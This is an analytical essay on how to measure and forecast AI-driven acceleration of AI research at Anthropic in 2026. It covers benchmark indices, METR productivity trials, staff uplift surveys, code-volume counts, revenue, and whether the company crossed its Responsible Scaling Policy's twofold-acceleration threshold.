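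It is hard to test independently whether the index has tracked the pace of progress since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled relies on the same kind of score. Agreement between the two is therefore no evidence that either measures what matters. The index is still the best public source for a question about the overall rate of progress, because it remains usable as models improve and no company can raise it much by training for one benchmark. It is, however, a poor source for a question about what AI can do in a job.

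### The argument over acceleration

Mythos Preview intensified the dispute over public scores in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that AI had made more than eight months of progress in two months. Benjamin Todd was more cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* An outside estimate put the model at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, which was on trend, while Anthropic's internal version of the index showed about six months of progress in two.

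A reader pointed out that both estimates came from the same measurement. Naam had produced the outside estimate by converting Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's scale. The result looked like an acceleration compared with Anthropic's earlier models but like ordinary progress compared with all developers' earlier models, as we would expect if Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

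- It was a fluke, or Anthropic catching up.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which suggests a much bigger model.
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that carry over from week-long tasks to month-long ones.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress itself had sped up.

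Todd favored the first two. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Mythos made them four times faster, but Greenblatt's estimate was 1.6 times. Todd calculated that this would make the overall pace only about 1.2 times faster, far short of the threefold increase that needed explaining.

If the jump was a fluke or a one-off purchase of compute, later models should have fallen back toward the trend. Fable 5.2's score seems to be evidence against both explanations. Scores rose 13 points in seven months, from 161 in April to 174 in November. That is 22 points a year, about 1.6 times the old rate. But with an error of up to two points in each score, the true rate could be anywhere from 15 to 29 points a year, or from roughly the old rate to double it.

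The time horizon, by contrast, was growing very fast but not visibly accelerating. Its doubling time was about 3.5 months at the start of 2026 and about 3.6 in November. Growth wasn't slowing either, although *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. However, a trend fitted to several years of models responds slowly to the latest few, whose estimates also have the widest intervals.

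*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the whole argument. Saying that progress has accelerated requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius for temperature, and no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small increase in score could reflect a very large increase in capability, "or the opposite, or anything between" (Lewis, 2026).

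I think this is right about capability, and it is a good reason not to read "twice the rate on the index" as "twice the progress". It doesn't make the index useless for forecasting. A question about points per year has a clear answer whatever a point means, and the answer is still informative if past changes in the index went with changes in something that people care about. That link is what Naam and the more bullish forecasters disagree about, so a question should test it directly:

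> Will a public model meet Epoch AI's employee standard on the work tasks it used in November 2026 before any public model scores 188 on the November 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index? The question resolves No if neither happens before January 1, 2029, and is annulled if Epoch AI stops running the work tasks before either happens.

The index would reach 188 in November 2027 on the old trend, or in May at double the rate. Someone who agrees with Naam should expect the score to come first, and someone who thinks benchmark gains carry over quickly to real work should expect the opposite.

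## Indicators from inside AI companies

Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do on tasks chosen in advance. To find out whether AI speeds up research, forecasters have to look at how much researchers get done. The available evidence comes from trials with software developers, staff surveys, code counts, a chart of automated research, and company revenue.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

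In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

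The developers thought they were taking 20% less time, or working 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, or worked 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. This is the main reason forecasters distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

The trial tested early-2025 tools with people working on code they knew thoroughly, where an AI assistant has the least to add, so the slowdown it found soon went out of date. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and how fast they actually worked may have lasted longer, because it depends on how people judge their own work as well as on the tools.

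### Who dropped out of the follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

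METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the study. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR had cut that pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

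Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and 4% less time with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 4%. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 80 hours to about 42, which is almost twice as fast.

We don't know how much was missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data under assumptions chosen to favor AI and found an overall speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in the unadjusted data. Assuming larger gains on the missing tasks would have given a higher figure. METR calls the experiment very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

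The trial also became harder to run as AI improved. Many developers now run several agents at once and work on something else while they wait, so the time spent on one task is hard to define. A question that resolves on the next such trial could understate the speedup, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. The measured speedup could even shrink while the real one grows. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose, either of which would be a better basis for resolving the question.

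### Staff surveys, from 1.25 to 12

Anthropic surveys its own staff about uplift and publishes results in its system cards. The figures have climbed quickly.

| AI system | Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Code | Median 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Researchers | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
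| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Median about 4 |
| Internal models | Autumn 2026 | Staff, informally | About 12 |

Cotra compared the last figure with an estimate of about 10 based on the overall pace of progress. Small changes in the table mean little. For example, the mean fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 although the newer model was better, probably because different people answered.

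Todd reports more modest results from a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its supporting software. Nobody had thought so of Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if the researchers discussed their answers further.

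The 2025 trial may still be a reason to discount reports like these. Anthropic cites it as a reason to think the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4. There are three obvious ways to apply such a discount to the report of 12.

| Correction | Uplift when staff report 12 |
|---|---|
| Divide by 1.5, as in METR's 2025 trial | 8 |
| Divide by 2.5, the ratio of the staff's 4 to Greenblatt's 1.6 for Mythos Preview | 4.8 |
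| Count only a fifth of the reported gain, which also turns 4 into 1.6 | 3.2 |

Greenblatt's 1.6 is a judgment, so the last two rows are no more certain than that judgment. But even the largest correction leaves a threefold uplift. Overestimation also can't easily explain the increase, because the exaggeration would have had to grow almost tenfold for true uplift to stay the same while reports rose from 1.25 to 12.

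The old discount may be too large for today's staff, because many of the developers in the 2025 trial had little practice with AI tools, and people are more likely to misjudge a 20% difference than to mistake a two-day job for a two-hour one. On the other hand, people gradually lose their sense of how fast they were without AI. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Staff also have a stake in the company's success, and heavy users are more likely to answer.

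The uplift reported in surveys rose before METR's estimate of doubled progress, and the surveys have no maximum score. But their results are easy to inflate, and nobody has checked them against timed work. A forecaster can reasonably conclude from them that uplift rose a lot in 2026, but shouldn't write a question whose answer depends on whether it is 4 or 8.

### Eight times as much code

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

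Even this number has an unclear baseline. Anthropic measures the eightfold figure against 2021–2025 in one place and against 2024 in another. Output was already rising in 2025, so including that year raises the baseline and makes the same multiple harder to reach. A forecasting question about code volume therefore has to specify the baseline years.

Research output can also grow much less than code output. Suppose a piece of research takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, and neither can replace the other. Coding eight times as fast reduces the total from 40 hours to 22.5, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding can at most double the researcher's speed.

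Thomas Kwa of METR noticed that this strict version can't be right for Anthropic. A researcher who finishes at most twice as many projects, each needing the same amount of code, produces at most twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. So either extra code can partly substitute for other work, for example when researchers run more experiments instead of planning carefully, or much of the extra code has little value.

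Kwa explored the first possibility using a formula in which code can substitute for other work to any chosen degree. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done.

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied speed of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
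|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very well (elasticity 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row, because the eightfold increase restricts both unknowns at once. The worse code is at replacing other work, the faster coding must be for people to have produced so much of it. The uplift does depend on the share of time that coding originally took. In the middle row, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3.

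The second possibility is harder to deal with. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. With an allowance for AI helping less with important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.6.

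Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models aren't much wordier. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents provide an uplift of a factor of about 2.5.

Low-value code can still inflate estimates of AI's contribution to research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had chosen not to spend four years of an engineer's time on them, so they were worth less than that to the company. Counting them as four years of research would overstate the gain.

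People also have to check what the agents produce, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. If review limits progress, code volume can keep rising with little effect on research.

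Code volume led the acceleration and has no upper limit, unlike the share of code that AI writes, which can't rise much further from 80%. It is much less clear how closely code volume tracks research. People could also easily inflate it if they had a reason to, although Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. If Anthropic published how its researchers now divide their time, outsiders could narrow the range of estimates a lot, because each row of Kwa's table implies a different division.

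### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That 26% is far below the 80% of code that Claude was already writing in May, as we would expect if AI takes over writing code well before it leads R&D work.

If the 26% is a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly but helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead. The share led by AI is therefore a better indicator of how close a company is to full automation than of how fast its research is going today.

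Anthropic also charted how the share of research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated this chart in November and got late 2027 as the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The date depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the share of tasks that AI leads had doubled from 13% to 26% in six months, where the 26% is real but the 13% and the six months are invented. Three ordinary assumptions about growth would then give very different dates.

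| Assumed growth | Months until AI leads 90% | Months until AI leads 99% |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles every six months | 11 | 12 |
| It gains 13 points every six months | 30 | 34 |
| It follows an S-curve, with the odds growing by a constant factor | 23 | 40 |

An S-curve is the natural choice if a few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest. On an S-curve, the last 9 points take almost as long as the 64 before them, and those last 9 matter most for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

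Extrapolation also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. If people move on to new work that AI can't do yet, the share could level off even as AI keeps taking over old tasks. If Anthropic stops counting tasks that nobody does by hand anymore, the share could fall. The simple extrapolation also leaves out automation's effect on the pace of progress, which would make the date earlier.

The measure is too new for anyone to say whether it leads or tracks anything, and Anthropic decides what counts as leading. This may improve, since Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give several outside organizations enough access to monitor figures like this one. But access alone won't make the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, contains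 redactions.

Deciding what to do is the hardest work to automate, and Anthropic has one early measurement of how well models do it. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen badly, and asked Claude models for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview five months later. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend across models is informative, but because the 129 moments were selected for researchers' mistakes, 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than the researchers.

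### Revenue

Revenue is much harder to inflate than survey results, because customers have to pay. Todd calls it a favorite indicator for this reason and because companies can use it to buy more chips. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and by spring 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

Much of that apparent acceleration may only reflect the faster-growing company's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Forecasting questions about acceleration should therefore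 cover each company separately.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue to its model because it wanted alternatives to METR's time horizon for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. The project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extended that relationship and guessed what the leading company's revenue would be when the Automated Coder arrived. Because the model links revenue to capability instead of the date, the forecast can change if data center growth slows or AI speeds up research.

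The revenue threshold is a guess, but fast revenue growth limits how far a wrong guess shifts the forecast date. The Project expects revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a threshold that is ten times too high delays the date by about 15 months.

Revenue is a better measure of how useful AI is to customers than of how much it speeds up AI research. It also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. In the early stages of an intelligence explosion, a company might keep its best model and most of its chips for its own research, so revenue could stall just as progress sped up. Fast revenue growth is therefore decent evidence that AI is becoming more useful, but slow growth isn't good evidence that research hasn't sped up.

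### Extrapolating uplift minus one

The Project gave most weight to its coding uplift method, in which the gain from AI (uplift minus one) doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches about 20. For example, as uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 to 3, the gain doubles from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. An increase from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means the gain over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

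Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff shouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration has been getting worse. That holds if people inflate the *gain* by a constant proportion, but not if they inflate the whole uplift, as the developers in METR's trial did. Those developers reported an uplift of 1.25, the same as Anthropic's starting figure, but were slower with AI. Anthropic's starting gain of 0.25 could therefore have been close to zero. Suppose the true uplift for Mythos Preview was 1.6. The gain then doubled every five and a half months if the true starting uplift was 1.25, but in less than three months if it was 1.1.

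The Project prefers this method to extrapolating time horizons because the date depends less on guesses about the level an Automated Coder needs and whether growth will speed up before then. It concedes that time horizon is easier to measure, which matters because a question about uplift currently has no trustworthy resolver.

A reader of the August post raised the deeper objection that speeding up human coders, by however much, doesn't show that AI could work without them. If people must do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, uplift is 20, but a company that fired its engineers would produce nothing. An uplift of 20 is good evidence that the Automated Coder is near, but showing that it has arrived requires a separate test.

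The Project found it somewhat encouraging that all three of its methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing its inputs.

With Kokotajlo's August inputs, the method gives a coding uplift of about 2.5 for November. By then, staff were reporting an uplift of 12 for their work as a whole, which is still 3.2 after the largest of the three discounts. Either the starting point was too low or growth was faster than Kokotajlo assumed. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the staff reports and got mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, later than most of their other methods gave. They thought the reports might be too high, but also that assuming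 steady exponential growth might be too cautious.

A better series would come from asking the same people the same question every three months, and checking their answers by paying some of them enough to do a random sample of their tasks without AI. Forecasters could then predict when the measured gain will next double.

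## A threshold tested in practice: twofold acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains a question about acceleration at Anthropic itself. It is a useful worked example because the evidence in 2026 was so close to the threshold that the answer depends on details of wording.

### What counts as a doubling

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets a threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is to build models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

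1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as in its fastest extended period without significant AI help.
2. The new rate is also double what Anthropic would have expected without that help.
3. It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year because compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

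Anyone resolving a question about this threshold would still have to make several rulings.

| Term | What the policy specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help | Which generations qualify, and when AI help became significant |
| Measure | "AI aggregate capabilities" | Which index or tests to use |
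| Sustained | The baseline has to cover three generations | How long the doubled rate has to last, or how firmly Anthropic has to expect it |
| Cause | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to hiring, compute or general productivity | How likely "plausible" is, and how much is "substantial" |
| Who decides | Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports | What happens if an outside reviewer disagrees |

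The word "fastest" makes the threshold harder to reach than a comparison with the average would. If progress over one run of three model generations was 15% faster than the average for the whole earlier period, a pace 1.9 times the average is only 1.65 times the fastest. Because benchmark scores are noisy, some run of generations will usually look fast by luck, which raises the pace needed to reach the threshold.

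The missing minimum duration has the opposite effect. In April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two, or over four times the old rate. If a two-month window counts, the first condition could have been met then.

Anthropic also has an incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. Once a model crosses it, the company must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on that model. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its competitors, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

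### From "very low" risk to "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. In a survey of 20 people, that mistake would shift the result by five percentage points. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

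METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A question on whether METR agreed with the February report could therefore resolve yes or no, depending on whether it asked about the conclusion or the argument. The question would also have to specify a version, since METR published a second review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

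Anthropic also reworded the threshold on April 2, clarifying its definition of a doubled rate after readers found the language unclear. It said the substance hadn't changed significantly. If a question opened in March had only linked to the policy, forecasters would have been unsure which version applied.

In its next risk report, published in August and covering its models as of July 15, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations no longer showed improvements because models were already scoring near the top. Released models had also become a poor guide to progress inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared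 more powerful than the best one on sale.

The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

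In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its "early warning threshold", which appears to mean the twofold acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The review came out 113 days after the date the report covered, which at double the old pace is enough time for progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

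Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. This statement can't resolve a forecasting question, because it would be consistent with Anthropic meeting the threshold the next day or never. Companies also use these filings to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so a warning in one is weaker evidence than a finding would be. But the statement suggests that Anthropic had not yet concluded it had crossed the threshold.

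### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its assessment of the acceleration on the same day as its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

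The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the page *epoch ai*, it draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Because the internal and public data overlap little, AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public index scores. An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

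In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded from this and the other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Whether this counts as a doubling depends on the rule that a question uses.

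| Rule for deciding | Result | "At least twice as fast?" |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | Yes, if "about" is good enough |
| Main AECI estimate, taken exactly | 1.9 | No |
| Main AECI estimate, rounded to a whole number | 2 | Yes |
| The whole 95% interval must be at or above 2 | 1.5 at the lower end | No |
| Other choices in analyzing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 | Either |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | No |
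| The leading indicator from the August report | 1.97 | No |

A question about the published estimate would resolve no, but there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is 2 or more, if the errors are distributed roughly as the interval implies. That figure is too precise, because the interval accounts only for errors in each model's score and not for METR's choices about which models to include and how to build the index.

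The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. If many tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement can solve many of them at once. If their difficulty is spread out, the same rise in scores takes a larger improvement. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier raised the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimize its models for its own internal benchmarks, in which case AECI would exaggerate the company's progress.

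People who summarized the assessment also described the baseline in different ways. METR compared the latest pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but also wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Cotra said the comparison was with the previous twelve months. These baselines all give the same factor if the earlier pace was steady, but not if Anthropic's progress slowed for a while. A question about whether the pace has doubled should therefore state the dates being compared.

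### Separating AI from the other causes

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

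One researcher described a way that AI could have helped, saying in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. But two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor, according to a count in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Another researcher's favored explanation appears in METR's report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

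The 80% figure is also easy to misread because it is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to about 1.2 without AI, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The question "Has progress doubled, mostly because of AI?" would come close to resolving yes, but "Has AI doubled progress?" would be a fairly clear no. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in August referred to AI's own effect, so it doesn't strictly contradict METR's later estimate that the overall pace had doubled.

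Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more of this experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

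Suppose AI makes labor 2.5 times as productive, and Anthropic also runs 2.5 times as much experiment compute as it otherwise would have. In this model, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. The extra compute alone would make it 1.5 times as fast, so removing AI loses two thirds of the gain. AI alone would make it 1.7 times as fast, so removing the extra compute loses more than half. These shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, it would be reasonable to credit AI with all of the gain.

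Anthropic's policy lists compute among the causes that don't count as automation, but it doesn't address compute that a company buys because of automation. This omission probably wouldn't prevent a yes under the policy, since 45% could still be "substantial". But if a question required AI to have caused most of the acceleration, the answer would depend on whether that compute counts.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

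Cotra thinks it has, based on METR's report and the text of the policy, and calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. METR's "about twice" and its 80% fit the speed and cause conditions quite well. The condition about further acceleration also looks likely to hold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year.

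Mowshowitz also accepts the doubling, but had already expected something like it. Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration had been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks earlier to about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. Including more of the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. A question that counted only released models could therefore have resolved no.

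After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, proposed a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing the research.

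If so, Anthropic could fail the second condition of its threshold. A company that had watched a competitor's rate double because of a new training method might have expected its own to double too, even without AI doing research. This explanation also fits METR's 1.4, because including other developers brings OpenAI's earlier speed-up into the baseline. But Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that the benefits of large-scale training came much later. The pace over the next year should help test this explanation, since OpenAI's progress was roughly steady after its one speed-up, while a feedback loop should make Anthropic's progress keep accelerating.

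dprkay replotted the AECI scores and found that a one-time jump with Mythos followed by faster growth also fit quite well. The later growth was 1.63 times the old rate, or 1.69 times if Mythos needed ten weeks to affect research. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in pace. dprkay suspects that the pace has only recently doubled and that it was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. A question about the current rate and a question about the yearly average could then resolve differently.

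On this evidence, Anthropic has not clearly *observed* a doubling by its own definition, because its estimate of 1.9 is below 2 and the definition uses the fastest earlier period as the baseline. But an *expected* doubling also counts, and Anthropic could reasonably expect to reach 2 after its estimate rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks. So Cotra's reading is probably right if "expect" is taken seriously, unless nostalgebraist is right about the cause.

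As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have made a public ruling. Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who approve the company's risk reports, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. The policy requires the next regular risk report by mid-February 2027. A question that required an explicit statement by Anthropic before the end of 2026 would currently be on track to resolve no, even though an outside evaluator had estimated a doubling.

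### When the resolver can't see the evidence

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

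The redactions affect questions about cause more than questions about speed. The AECI estimate is public, along with its interval and the main alternatives, but METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI are redacted. Competitors would want to know what makes research faster, so future assessments will probably redact similar reasoning. Questions about causes will therefore often depend on an evaluator's judgment that the public can't check.

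The criteria have to specify whether resolvers can accept the evaluator's conclusion or only evidence that outsiders can check. If they accept only checkable evidence, the question about cause resolves as Ambiguous. If they accept the conclusion, it resolves yes, but forecasters are then partly predicting METR's judgment. Accepting the conclusion seems better here, since METR saw the data, took no payment and published estimates that counted against its own headline. This would be harder to justify for an evaluator that had done none of these things.

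Outsiders must also decide how much the hidden evidence should persuade them. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than its public one. METR did base its judgment partly on redacted evidence, but it also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Suppose someone thinks, from the public evidence, that there is a 40% chance the doubling is real, and that METR would be three times as likely to reach its conclusion if it were real than if it weren't. They should raise their probability to 67%. If they think METR would probably have reached the same conclusion either way, they should hardly change it.

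Secrecy also gives insiders an advantage in prediction markets. Anthropic's policy is to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. In a real-money market on the August report, all of them could have known about the estimate just below 2 while other traders had to guess. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. That would help lawmakers, but it would help resolve a public forecasting question only if they published what they received.

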